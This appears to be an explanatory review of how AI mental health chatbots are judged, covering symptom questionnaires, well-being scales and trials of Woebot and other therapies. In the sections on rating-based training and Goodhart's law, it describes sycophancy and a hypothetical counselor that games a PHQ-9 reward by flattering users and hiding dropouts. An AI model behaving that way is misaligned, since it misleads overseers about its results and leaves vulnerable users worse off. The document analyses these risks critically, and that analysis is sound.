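# What AI Mental Health Tools Should Aim At: Avoiding Crises, Holding Attention, Lowering Symptoms or Helping People Flourish

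## AI counselors and the four yardsticks used to judge them

An AI counselor is any AI system that people use for emotional support or therapy, whether or not its developer built it for that. The term covers apps that teach exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a talk therapy in which people learn to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. It also covers ChatGPT when someone uses it to talk about a breakup. Developers, researchers, regulators and insurers judge these systems in different ways. Some look at how a system handles emergencies, some at how much people use it, and some at symptoms of depression and anxiety. A few look at whether users' lives go better. A system can do well by one standard and badly by another. For example, a person may use a chatbot every evening without becoming any less depressed.

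### Three kinds of AI counselor

The first chatbots were scripted. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum introduced ELIZA in 1966. The program searched a user's sentence for keywords and turned them into questions, so if someone mentioned trouble with a mother, it invited them to say more about her. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* recounts that users found this comforting, to Weizenbaum's surprise. For decades afterwards, chatbots still used "if–then" rules to choose among prewritten lines, according to *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*. Woebot, the best-known therapy chatbot of this kind, used language software to interpret what a user typed and simple rules to deliver CBT, according to Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026) in *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large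 Language Model-Based Chatbots* explains that rules keep a chatbot close to a structured treatment but also make it inflexible and poor at grasping what people mean.

Purpose-built generative chatbots, such as Therabot, have no fixed script. Each runs on a large language model that its developer has adapted to mental health work. The model composes each reply afresh from patterns in a vast body of text. The switch from scripts has been quick. Woebot's app closed in 2025, and Wysa, once fully rule-based, now places generative AI inside a fixed framework, according to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*.

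General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are the remaining kind. Their developers built them for many tasks, but people have also used them to talk about their troubles.

### How many people use them

Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 asked an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to the November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing arm of the US Congress. *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,009 young people by the research organization RAND, puts the share at 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people, up from 13.1% a year earlier. A similar share, 19.8%, had received counseling from a professional. Among those who asked chatbots for advice, about 43% did so at least monthly, and 63% had told nobody.

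Among adults, the figures depend heavily on whom researchers count. In February 2026, 10% of all US adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, the share using them for emotional support or advice was about twice as high, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026) reports a much higher figure, from a study that counted only adults who already used generative AI and included a wider range of help. Nearly a third of them had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. So many of the people who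 bring their troubles to these systems are seriously unwell, whatever the developers intended.

### Four yardsticks and four uses

| Yardstick | What people count | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis measure | How well a system detects and answers acute danger, such as suicidal intent or psychosis | Fewer failures |
| Engagement | Messages, minutes, active days, returns | More use |
| Symptom score | A questionnaire total for the signs of a disorder | Lower |
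| Well-being measure | A questionnaire total for positive states and functioning, such as the WHO-5 | Higher |

Each of these yardsticks can be used in four ways. A developer can train a model so that its replies score better on it. A product team can track it each week and keep the changes that improve it. Researchers can use it to test a finished system. A regulator, health service or insurer can make approval or payment depend on it, although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized no mental health chatbot as of November 2026.

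The same yardstick often appears in more than one of these places. ChatGPT, for instance, monitors conversations for signs of suicidal thinking and points users to crisis lines, as Cooper and colleagues note. Crisis detection is part of running the product here, but outside researchers can also use it as a test by counting how often it fails. Some tests need no human users. *MindEval* (2025) has language models act as clinicians in simulated therapy conversations, which software then grades. Other tests combine several yardsticks. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) followed 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to 12 months, tracked their clinical and social outcomes, and had clinicians review the chatbot's automated safety guardrails.

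A questionnaire score is more likely to be distorted when an AI is trained to raise it than when it is only used to evaluate the AI. A researcher who gives users a questionnaire once, at the end of a study, does little to distort their answers. Training, however, makes a very large number of small adjustments to the AI, all in whatever direction raises the score.

### The PHQ-9 and GAD-7

The PHQ-9, for depression, and the GAD-7, for anxiety, are the standard short symptom questionnaires. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, took its nine items straight from the criteria by which American psychiatrists then diagnosed depression. Patients rate how often each problem has bothered them over the past two weeks:

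- little interest or pleasure in things
- low mood or hopelessness
- too little or too much sleep
- tiredness
- poor appetite or overeating
- a sense of being a failure
- trouble concentrating
- slowness or restlessness that others could notice
- thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead

Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 27. The GAD-7 is scored the same way, with seven items and a maximum of 21. *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues, 2006) lists the items as nervousness, uncontrollable worry, excessive worry, trouble relaxing, restlessness, irritability and a fear that something awful might happen.

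| Severity | PHQ-9 | GAD-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| Mild | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 10–14 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | (no such band) |
| Severe | 20–27 | 15–21 |

To check the PHQ-9, a mental health professional who had not seen the scores interviewed 580 patients. Of those with major depression, 88% had scored 10 or more, and 88% of the other patients had scored below 10. That is good for a form that takes a few minutes, but a high score is not a diagnosis. Only 41 of the 580 patients had major depression, and of the 103 who scored 10 or more, 36 had it.

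Neither questionnaire has an item about anything going well. A total of zero means that none of the listed problems has bothered the person lately, but that person may still lack friendships or a sense of purpose. Both forms end with a question about how much the problems have interfered with work, home life and getting along with people, but the answer does not count toward the total. The totals are still partly related to the rest of life. Kroenke and colleagues found that worse PHQ-9 scores went with worse social functioning, at a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation, so many people must function better or worse than their symptom score suggests.

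*Digital mental health interventions as stand-alone vs. augmented treatment as usual* follows a common convention that counts a change of 5 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 points on the GAD-7 as meaningful. Setting such thresholds involves two separate questions.

One test is whether the patient notices the change. Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, compared score changes with patients' own reports in two depression trials with 1,122 participants. They looked for the change at which a patient had an even chance of reporting feeling better. This averaged 3.7 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.3 on the GAD-7. But patients with very mild symptoms needed no change, while the most severely depressed needed a fall of up to 14 points on the PHQ-9.

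The other question is whether the change is real, since people's answers vary from one occasion to the next even when their condition stays the same. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal detectable change of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, pooled data from 42,548 people to estimate how much. Their formula multiplies the typical error in a single score by √2, because a change involves two scores, and then by 1.96 for 95% confidence. An error of about 2.06 points gives a threshold of about 5.7, which in practice means a fall of six points. The threshold is an approximation, because few studies retest people soon enough and the researchers had to infer the error from how consistently people answered the items on one occasion. NHS Talking Therapies, England's public therapy service, already uses a six-point threshold on the PHQ-9. Together, the two results mean that a patient can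 feel better after a change too small to distinguish from noise using her score alone.

### Reading a trial

Noise matters less in group averages, because individual errors tend to cancel out. But people often seek help when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway, so an improvement among chatbot users after two months does not by itself show that the chatbot helped. This is the main weakness of studies that only follow users over time, including the one with 299 adults.

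Researchers deal with this by randomization, assigning people by chance to the treatment or to a comparison group, called the control, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck. With a waitlist control, the comparison group gets nothing during the trial and the treatment afterwards. This design can show whether the treatment works better than nothing, but any advantage may come partly from hope or from the attention that comes with taking part. An active control group gets something else to do or take, which is a harder test for the treatment. Bauer-Staeb and colleagues drew on two trials with different kinds of control. One gave 653 patients either the antidepressant sertraline or a placebo pill. The other gave 469 patients their usual care, with or without added CBT, so its control group got real treatment but nothing to match the hours with a therapist.

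Trials usually report their result as an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are). It is usually written as d, or as g when corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. At the start of the sertraline trial, PHQ-9 scores had a standard deviation of 5.8 points, so a moderate effect would mean that the treated group ended 2.9 points lower than the control group.

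A confidence interval shows how much chance might have affected the result. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference. If a chatbot trial has 50 people in each group, the same spread of scores, and a difference of 2.9 points, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 5.2 points. The chatbot probably helped, but the benefit could be trivial or large. If the interval had included zero, the trial could not have ruled out that the chatbot had no effect.

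### How developers train models on human ratings

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which makes it fluent but not very helpful. Developers then show people pairs of replies to the same message and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second model, called the reward model, to give any reply a score that predicts people's preferences. In the standard version, if two replies have equal scores, a rater is predicted to be equally likely to choose either one. If one scores a point higher, the predicted chance that the rater will choose it is about 73%. Finally, the developers have the language model write many replies and adjust it toward those that the reward model scores highly. Some developers also use reactions from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up.

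Raters judge a reply when they read it, so they cannot know whether it will help someone a month later. Because people like agreement, a model trained on their ratings can drift into sycophancy, which is unjustified agreement with or flattery of the user. GAO lists the reward signals used in training among the things companies must adjust to reduce it. Satisfaction surveys may have the same problem. In RAND's sample, 92% of the young people who had asked chatbots for advice called it somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers warn that this may reflect flattery more than good guidance.

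### Goodhart's law

A rater's approval, symptom scores and minutes of use are all proxies, or stand-ins for outcomes that are hard to measure directly. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

This could happen with the PHQ-9. Suppose a company rewards its counselor for the average fall in PHQ-9 scores over eight weeks, counting only users who fill in the second questionnaire. It tries two versions on 100 people each, all with a starting score of 16.

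Version A works through painful subjects with people. Everyone's depression score falls by 4 points, everyone returns the form, and the reward is 4. Version B keeps the conversation pleasant and presents the form right after a cheerful exchange, which makes scores 2 points lower than they would be on an ordinary afternoon. Of its 100 users, 80 improve by 3 points. The other 20 get worse by 2 points, stop using it and never fill in the form. The recorded fall is 3 + 2 = 5, while the true average is (80 × 3 − 20 × 2) / 100 = 2. Training would favor version B, even though it did half as much good. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it or the model trying to cheat, because training strengthens whatever raises the reward. The PHQ-9's 88% accuracy doesn't prevent this, because it was measured in patients whose answers weren't used to reward anyone.

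Cutoffs can also be gamed. *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy* examines a rule for judging therapy services that counts a depression case as a success if the PHQ-9 score is above 8 before treatment and below 9 after it. A drop from 9 to 8 therefore counts as a success, while a drop from 27 to 9 does not. A counselor rewarded under this rule would gain most from treating people who start just above the cutoff. Requiring a drop of at least six points removes that incentive, but then nobody who starts at 5 or below can count as a success.

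## How psychology measures well-being, and whether therapy can aim at it

The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 cover only problems, so psychologists have written other questionnaires to measure how well people are doing. These are worth using only if well-being is more than the absence of illness. If it isn't, they measure the same thing as a symptom score, only in reverse, and an AI counselor that reduces symptoms automatically raises well-being.

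### Keyes's two-continua model

The sociologist Corey Keyes argued that well-being is more than the absence of mental illness. His two-continua model places everyone on two scales, one for mental illness and one for mental health. He called people high on the mental health scale "flourishing" and people low on it "languishing", and he held that either state can occur with or without a mental disorder.

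Keyes (2005), in *Mental Illness and/or Mental Health?*, tested the model on a national survey of 3,032 US adults aged 25 to 74. Interviewers had phoned them in 1994 and 1995 and asked about symptoms of major depression, generalized anxiety, panic disorder and alcohol dependence over the past year. The participants then filled in booklets about their emotional, psychological and social well-being. Emotional well-being meant good moods and satisfaction with life. Keyes measured psychological well-being with six scales by the psychologist Carol Ryff, on self-acceptance, relationships, personal growth, purpose, autonomy and "environmental mastery", which roughly means coping with one's responsibilities. Social well-being, which came from his earlier work, meant belonging to a community and contributing to it.

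Each person had seven scores, four for illness and three for well-being. Keyes analyzed them with confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a few hidden causes, or factors, can account for the correlations among a set of scores. A single factor running from ill to well fit poorly, with a misfit of 583 on a standard statistic where lower is better. Two unrelated factors fit only slightly better, at 557, but allowing the two factors to correlate reduced the misfit to 162. The correlation between them was −0.53. People with more symptoms tended to have lower well-being, but the two factors shared only about a quarter of their variation (the correlation squared is 0.28).

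Keyes divided the scores on each well-being scale into thirds. He counted people as flourishing if they scored in the top third on at least one of the two emotional scales and at least six of the 11 others. He counted them as languishing if they scored in the bottom third on at least one emotional scale and at least six of the others.

| | Languishing | In between | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
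| No disorder in the past year | 9.8% | 50.6% | 16.6% |
| At least one of the four disorders | 7.0% | 14.5% | 1.4% |

Only about one in five of the people without a disorder were flourishing, and about one in eight were languishing. The languishing group averaged less than one symptom of any of the four illnesses, so they did not simply have mild cases of those illnesses. Hardly anyone had the opposite combination of flourishing with a disorder.

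Languishing was also associated with trouble coping and weaker relationships. Among people who languished without a disorder, 64% said they often felt helpless in dealing with life's problems, compared with 34% of people who had a disorder but weren't languishing. Only 18% of the first group felt strongly that a friend really cared about them, compared with 52% of the second. These comparisons are close to circular, because Keyes had used questions about relationships and coping to decide who was languishing. Missed work is a cleaner test, and it was more common in the group with a disorder. In the past month, 13% of them had lost at least a day of work to their mental health, compared with 8% of people who languished without a disorder.

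### One scale or two?

The older view, which *Positive versus negative mental health in emerging adulthood* describes as still common, is that illness and well-being are opposite ends of one scale. Keyes's figures do not rule it out. He defined flourishing by rank, so no more than about a third of people could score high on any one scale, however well they were doing. His figure of 18% flourishing therefore depends as much on his cutoffs as on how well Americans were doing, and he acknowledged that different criteria would change the figures.

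The illness scores also clustered near zero. Out of seven possible symptoms of depression, people had 0.84 on average, and most had none. A symptom count can't show differences in well-being among people with no symptoms, so Keyes's two sets of scores may have correlated imperfectly even if both measured the same thing. One set also came from a phone interview about the past year and the other from a written form about the past month or life in general, and such differences in method tend to weaken correlations.

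Later studies have mostly supported Keyes. *The Importance of Measuring Mental Wellbeing in the Context of Psychological Distress* cites a review by Iasiello and colleagues that found support for two continua in 82 of 83 studies, including some from outside the West. *Validation of the mental health continuum-short form* lists American adolescents and Dutch adults among the groups where researchers have found the same two factors. But one of the usual tests is whether two correlated factors fit the data better than one. That test is easy to pass, because two factors can fit better whenever the correlation between them is clearly less than perfect.

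*Efficacy of a Modified Digital Unified Protocol* (Long, Spencer-Laitt and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier trial of CBT programs. After treatment, 38% of participants had few negative feelings and many positive ones, while another 25% had few negative feelings but still relatively few positive ones. So about two in five of the people who were no longer distressed had not regained much pleasure or enthusiasm. The paper also cites evidence that good and bad feelings are more strongly opposed under stress and more independent in calmer times. A single scale running from bad feelings to good may therefore describe a person in crisis quite well, but a few months later the same person may be better described by a separate scale for each.

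The dispute matters less than it might seem for judging an AI counselor. Even if there is only one scale, the PHQ-9 covers just its lower part, so researchers still need another measure for the rest.

### The main questionnaires

Well-being questionnaires are based on different ideas of a good life. The World Health Organization's WHO-5 is almost entirely about mood and energy. The Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Wellbeing Scale (WEMWBS) also covers thinking clearly and feeling close to others. The Mental Health Continuum Short Form is a brief version of Keyes's approach. The PERMA-Profiler is named after psychologist Martin Seligman's list of the parts of well-being: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

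The broadest measure here is by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who defines flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good, including their surroundings. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) lists the measure's six domains as happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships, which count as good in themselves, and financial security, which counts as a means to the other five.

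| Well-being measure | Sample content | Scoring (higher is better) | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 | Cheerful, calm, active, rested, interested in daily life | 5 items, 0–5 each; the sum times 4 gives 0–100 | Past two weeks |
| WEMWBS | Optimistic, useful, close to other people | 14 items, 1–5 each; total 14–70 | Past two weeks |
| Mental Health Continuum Short Form | Happy, part of a community, sense of direction | 14 items, 0–5 each; total 0–70, or a category from languishing to flourishing | Past month |
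| Ryff's scales | "I like most parts of my personality" | Six scales of 3 to 20 items, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" | None |
| PERMA-Profiler | Joy, absorption in activities, support from others | 23 items, 0–10 each; an average for each part | Mostly "in general" |
| Diener's Flourishing Scale | Purposeful life, rewarding relationships, respect from others | 8 items, 1–7 each; total 8–56 | None |
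| VanderWeele's measure | Satisfaction with life, sense of purpose, worry about expenses | 12 items, 0–10 each; total 0–120 | Mostly none |

The period a questionnaire covers affects what a trial can find. Answers about the past two weeks can change within a month of starting treatment. Ryff's scales measure what a person is like in general, so an eight-week trial could miss a real improvement that had just begun.

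Other instruments measure personal recovery or everyday functioning rather than symptoms or well-being in the usual sense. Personal recovery means living a life one finds worthwhile, with or without remaining symptoms, and the idea came largely from people with long-term mental illness. To measure it, researchers developed the Questionnaire about the Process of Recovery (QPR) with people who had experienced psychosis, some of whom would never be free of voices or unusual beliefs. Functioning scales record how hard people find it to work, run a home or get along with others.

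| Measure | Sample content | Scoring | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReQoL-10 (Recovering Quality of Life) | Hope, trust, loneliness, coping | 10 items, 0–4 each; total 0–40, higher is better | Past week |
| QPR | Purpose, taking charge of one's life, feeling part of society | 15 items, 0–4 each; total 0–60, higher is better | Past week |
| Work and Social Adjustment Scale (WSAS) | Trouble with work, chores, leisure and relationships | 5 items, 0–8 each; total 0–40, higher is worse | The present |
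| WHODAS 2.0 (World Health Organization) | Difficulty concentrating, getting around, washing, joining in | 12 or 36 items; higher is worse | Past 30 days |
| Client-set goals | Up to three goals in the client's own words | Progress on each from 0 to 10 | The present |

Goals that clients set for themselves fit them better than any fixed list. One client may want to sleep through the night and another to call her brother. But such goals make it hard to compare services, because a client who reaches an easy goal scores as well as one who makes major changes in her life. A counselor rewarded for clients' progress on goals could also steer them toward easy ones.

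A second measure can show differences between users with the same PHQ-9 score. Suppose two users, Ruth and Omar, both score 4 on the PHQ-9, with one point each for low interest, poor sleep, tiredness and trouble concentrating. On the WHO-5, Ruth's answers are 4, 4, 3, 3 and 4, which add up to 18 and give her a score of 72 out of 100. Omar's answers are 2, 3, 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 10 and give him a score of 40, below the cutoff of 50 that clinicians commonly use for poor well-being.

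On the PHQ-9, both have minimal depression. A counselor can lower either score by at most 4 points, less than the 5 that researchers usually count as meaningful. If only PHQ-9 scores are rewarded, there is no incentive to notice that Omar is rarely cheerful or energetic, even though his WHO-5 score could rise by 60 points. He may not want a chatbot's help with that, and deciding for him that he needs it could be called paternalistic.

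### Objections to well-being scores

The WHO-5 is especially open to the objection that well-being measures are depression questionnaires in reverse. Four of its five items ask about feeling cheerful, active, rested and interested in daily life, which are close to the opposites of the PHQ-9's low mood, tiredness, poor sleep and lack of interest. The fifth, feeling calm, reverses much of the GAD-7. A therapy that relieves depression should therefore raise WHO-5 scores even if it does nothing for a person's friendships or sense of purpose. Ruth and Omar show that symptom and WHO-5 scores can still differ, because someone who isn't bothered by a problem may not feel good most of the time. But anyone who wants evidence of flourishing should also ask about purpose and relationships, and report those answers separately.

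A harder problem is that well-being questionnaires may favor some cultures' values over others. One of Ryff's autonomy items is "I tend to be influenced by people with strong opinions", and agreeing with it lowers a person's score. In a family or society that values deference to elders, agreeing may be a sign of maturity. Keyes warned that his scales might favor Western ideas of a good life and that the parts of well-being probably vary by country. Studies that find two factors outside the West do not settle this, since a questionnaire can have the same overall structure in two countries while the same score means different things. The problem is much larger for a company that sets one target score for users everywhere than for researchers who randomly assign people within one country and compare the groups, because those groups have roughly the same mix of values.

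Symptom scores have cultural problems too. *Measuring Positive Mental Health and Depression in Africa* notes that people who use mental health care in sub-Saharan Africa face stigma, and argues against relying only on diagnosing and treating disorders there. Some people may find it easier to answer questions about a good life than to admit to a disorder.

People also tend to give the answers they think others want. This is a particular risk when a therapy teaches clients to notice what is going well, since they may learn to describe their lives more cheerfully without living any differently. A waitlist control does not help much, because people on a waitlist have no therapist to please. A better study compares two credible therapies of the same length and adds interviews by someone who doesn't know which therapy each person received. An AI counselor that gives its own questionnaire at the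 end of a friendly conversation has neither a comparison therapy nor an independent interviewer.

The last objection is that people adapt. Someone who loses the use of her legs may report being almost as satisfied a few years later as she was before. If she has built a life she values, that is what personal recovery means. But people can also get used to a cruel partner or a dead-end job, and a counselor could raise their scores by helping them put up with it. Standards can also rise. After good therapy, a man may expect more of his friends and so rate his friendships lower. Researchers can partly check for these shifts by asking people at the end of treatment to rate again how they were at the start. They can also look at facts that depend less on a person's standards, such as days worked or evenings spent with friends. Ruan and colleagues recommend combining questionnaires with such behavioral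 and administrative records.

### What patients say they want

When researchers have asked patients what counts as getting better, many have put positive goals first. In *How Should Remission From Depression Be Defined?* (2006), the psychiatrist Mark Zimmerman and colleagues had 535 outpatients in treatment for depression rate 16 possible signs that depression had gone. The signs that patients most often rated very important were:

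- features of positive mental health, such as optimism and self-confidence
- a return to one's usual, normal self
- a return to one's usual level of functioning

*Positive affect treatment targets reward sensitivity* (Craske, Meuret and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2015 study that similarly found that patients with depression saw regaining positive mood as their main goal, ahead of reducing symptoms.

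Answers to open-ended questions are more mixed. *Identifying Outcomes for Depression That Matter to Patients* (Chevance, Ravaud and colleagues, 2020) asked about 3,000 patients, caregivers and health professionals what treatment should improve. The researchers sorted the answers into 80 outcomes, 64 of them symptoms and 16 about functioning. One of the symptoms was mental pain, which has no item of its own on the PHQ-9. Patients pick optimism when it is on the list, but many also want to stop hurting, and nothing in either study suggests that they would trade one for the other. Both studies were about treatment for depression, while many people who talk to a general-purpose assistant have no diagnosis and aren't looking for treatment.

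### Positive Affect Treatment

Ordinary treatment lowers negative emotion more than it raises positive emotion. The psychologist Michelle Craske and her colleagues cite a reanalysis of an earlier trial that found this pattern for both cognitive therapy and antidepressants. They designed Positive Affect Treatment to raise positive emotion directly.

Positive Affect Treatment takes 15 weekly sessions. Clients first plan enjoyable activities and afterwards relive the best moments in detail in their imagination. They then practice noticing the good side of experiences, giving themselves credit when things go well and imagining good future events. Later sessions use exercises in gratitude and generosity. The researchers compared it with an equally long therapy called Negative Affect Treatment, in which clients face situations they have been avoiding, question their fearful predictions and learn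 to regulate their breathing.

They have run three randomized trials in Los Angeles and Dallas, all with adults whose depression or anxiety interfered with their lives. *Positive Affect Treatment for Depression and Anxiety* (2019) reported the first. The second and third enrolled only people with very low positive emotion, and *Positive Affect Treatment for Depression, Anxiety, and Low Positive Affect* (Meuret, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2026) reported the third. The table shows the advantage of Positive Affect Treatment over the comparison therapy. Anhedonia means loss of interest or pleasure.

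| Trial | Adults | Last assessment | Self-reported positive emotion | Anhedonia, rated by an interviewer | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Positive Affect Treatment for Depression and Anxiety* | 96 | Six-month follow-up | Higher (d = 0.67) | Not an outcome | Lower depression (d = 0.34) and anxiety (d = 0.30) |
| Craske and colleagues | 85 | End of treatment | Higher (d = 0.47) | No difference | Lower combined score for depression, anxiety and stress (d = 0.44) |
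| Meuret and colleagues | 98 | One-month follow-up | No significant difference | No significant difference | Lower combined score for depression, anxiety and stress (d = 0.55) |

In all three trials, the therapy aimed at positive emotion improved symptoms more than a therapy aimed at negative feelings did. In the first trial, an estimated 1.7% of people who received the positive-emotion therapy had suicidal thoughts at follow-up, compared with 12.0% of those who received the other therapy, although among 96 people this is a difference of only a few cases.

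The evidence that the treatment raises positive emotion is weaker than its name suggests. In the second trial, participants reported more positive emotion, but interviewers who didn't know which therapy they had received saw no difference in anhedonia. Participants may have partly learned to give more cheerful answers, or the interviewers' four-point scale may have missed a modest change. In the third trial, even the advantage in self-reported positive emotion was not significant. ReachMD's *Positive Affect Treatment Improves Clinical Status in Low Positive Affect* (2026), a medical news report, attributes the treatment's overall advantage mainly to symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress. *New study finds treating anhedonia yields better outcomes for depression and anxiety*, from Meuret's university, SMU, presents the trial as a sign that targeting positive emotions directly is a more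 powerful approach. If so, one would expect a clear advantage in positive emotion over the comparison group, which the trial did not find.

The comparison therapy was also easier to outperform than ordinary CBT. The researchers left out anything meant to raise positive emotion so that the two therapies would differ as much as possible, but ordinary CBT for depression often includes planning pleasant activities. The trials therefore show that Positive Affect Treatment can outperform a version of CBT without such elements, not that it can outperform CBT as therapists usually practice it.

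### Augmented Depression Therapy against CBT

Dunn, Widnall and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary clinical and cost effectiveness of augmented depression therapy*, compared Augmented Depression Therapy with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). They recruited 82 adults in Devon, England, mostly from public therapy waiting lists. All had major depression and had lost interest or pleasure on more than half of recent days. They randomly assigned 41 to CBT, with up to 20 sessions, and 41 to Augmented Depression Therapy, with up to 15 sessions and five boosters over the following year.

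In Augmented Depression Therapy, the client first works out what she values, such as being a good friend or doing useful work, and then sets goals to match. The therapist treats depression as a set of habits that get in the way of those goals, and helps her cope with setbacks and enjoy things when they go well. CBT in this trial also included pleasant activities, but the therapists concentrated on finding and solving problems.

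The trial had two main outcomes, the PHQ-9 and the WEMWBS. On the WEMWBS, the British average is 51.6, and Dunn and colleagues counted scores below 43 as languishing. These are the average scores of the participants who filled in the forms:

| | Before | 6 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9, CBT | 18.1 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| PHQ-9, Augmented Depression Therapy | 18.2 | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| WEMWBS, CBT | 29.3 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
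| WEMWBS, Augmented Depression Therapy | 30.4 | 44.0 | 43.2 |

Both therapies helped a great deal, and ordinary CBT raised well-being by more than 11 points although that was not its main aim. After adjustment for differences at the start, Augmented Depression Therapy did better than CBT at six months, by 1.35 points on the PHQ-9 (d = 0.23) and 2.64 points on the WEMWBS (d = 0.27). Both confidence intervals included zero, so the trial does not establish that it works better than CBT. It is unlikely to be much worse. Even at the unfavorable ends of the intervals, it would be 1.00 point worse than CBT on the PHQ-9 and 1.71 points worse on the WEMWBS, differences that Dunn and colleagues regarded as too small to matter.

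The follow-up results hint that Augmented Depression Therapy has a more lasting benefit than CBT. Among people who had recovered at six months and stayed in contact, 8 of 24 relapsed after Augmented Depression Therapy, compared with 11 of 18 after CBT. Here too the interval included no difference, and a third of participants were missing from the main questionnaires by 18 months. The two therapies also had different therapists, only four for one and six for the other, so a couple of unusually good ones could have produced a gap of this size. Daily functioning, measured by the WSAS, was almost the same in both groups at six months. Even after Augmented Depression Therapy, which made well-being its main goal, the average participant's well-being was still nearly 8 points below the British average.

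### Adding positive emotion to a digital program

The later trial by Long and colleagues is closer to how people use an AI counselor, because participants worked through a 12-week program online and their only support from clinicians was a weekly exchange of messages. All 120 adults had an anxiety, depressive or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Forty received a standard program for handling difficult emotions, and the other 80 received the same program with added material on savoring good experiences and other ways to build positive emotion.

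The extra material made no detectable difference to any outcome. Both groups had fewer symptoms and somewhat higher flourishing scores, and these gains lasted through the three-month follow-up. Positive emotion rose by week eight in both groups and then faded. The trial was large enough to detect a moderate advantage but could have missed a small one. It also did not select people for low positive emotion, as the later trials of Positive Affect Treatment did, so many participants may have had little need for the added exercises. Other digital programs have done better when compared with weaker alternatives or tested in narrower groups. Long and colleagues describe a trial of SkillJoy, a phone app that teaches savoring, in 85 people with generalized anxiety disorder. SkillJoy users gained more positive emotion than the control group, and their worry and depression fell further. The Flourish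 and Kai trials tested whether chatbots can also improve well-being.

Long and colleagues would rather have therapy give people more choice over their emotions than push everyone toward feeling happier. They do not think more positive emotion is always better. Someone in mourning, for example, may hold back good feelings to stay close to the person who died.

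## Woebot and Therabot: chatbots tested on symptom scores

Most randomized trials of therapy chatbots use symptom scores as their main outcome. The best-known examples are a 2017 trial of Woebot, which followed a script, and a 2025 trial of Therabot, which writes its own replies. In both, the chatbot group ended with lower depression scores than the control group. Neither trial shows much about other parts of the participants' lives.

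### Woebot's two-week trial

Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, used a US university's social media to recruit 70 people aged 18 to 28 who said they had symptoms of depression or anxiety. A computer randomly assigned 34 to Woebot and 36 to a free e-book about depression in college students. Alison Darcy had founded the company that made Woebot.

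Each day, Woebot asked the students what was going on and how they felt. It then taught a piece of CBT through a short video or a word game, such as one about spotting distorted thoughts. It also sent reminders and followed up on goals. The students checked in 12 times on average over the two weeks. Afterwards, both groups filled in the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and a questionnaire about positive feelings (such as being interested or excited) and negative ones (such as being scared or ashamed). These are the average scores after adjustment for differences at the start:

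| | Woebot | E-book | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (lower is better) | 11.1 | 13.7 | Yes (d = 0.44) |
| GAD-7 (lower is better) | 17.4 | 16.8 | No |
| Positive feelings, 10–50 (higher is better) | 26.9 | 26.0 | No |
| Negative feelings, 10–50 (lower is better) | 26.0 | 27.5 | No |

Depression scores may have fallen even though feelings hardly differed between the groups because the PHQ-9 items that improved most were not about mood. In the Woebot group, the item on slowness or restlessness improved most (d = 2.09), followed by appetite (d = 0.65). Low mood (d = 0.14) and tiredness (d = 0.06) barely changed. But an effect of 2.09 is too large to trust in a group of 34, and the researchers did not compare single items with the e-book group. The trial was also too small to detect a modest change in feelings.

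The comparison with the e-book was weak in other ways. In the e-book group, 31% never filled in the second set of forms, against 9% of the Woebot group, so the researchers had to estimate the missing scores statistically. The students also knew which group they were in. Because the e-book taught no CBT, the researchers could not tell whether the conversation itself helped or only the CBT lessons in it. Fitzpatrick and colleagues suggested an interactive CBT program as a better control.

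Students gave Woebot an average satisfaction rating of 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the e-book. One student hoped to be friends with it forever. A company that tracked only use and approval would have seen a clear success, even though the students' anxiety fell no more than it did with the e-book.

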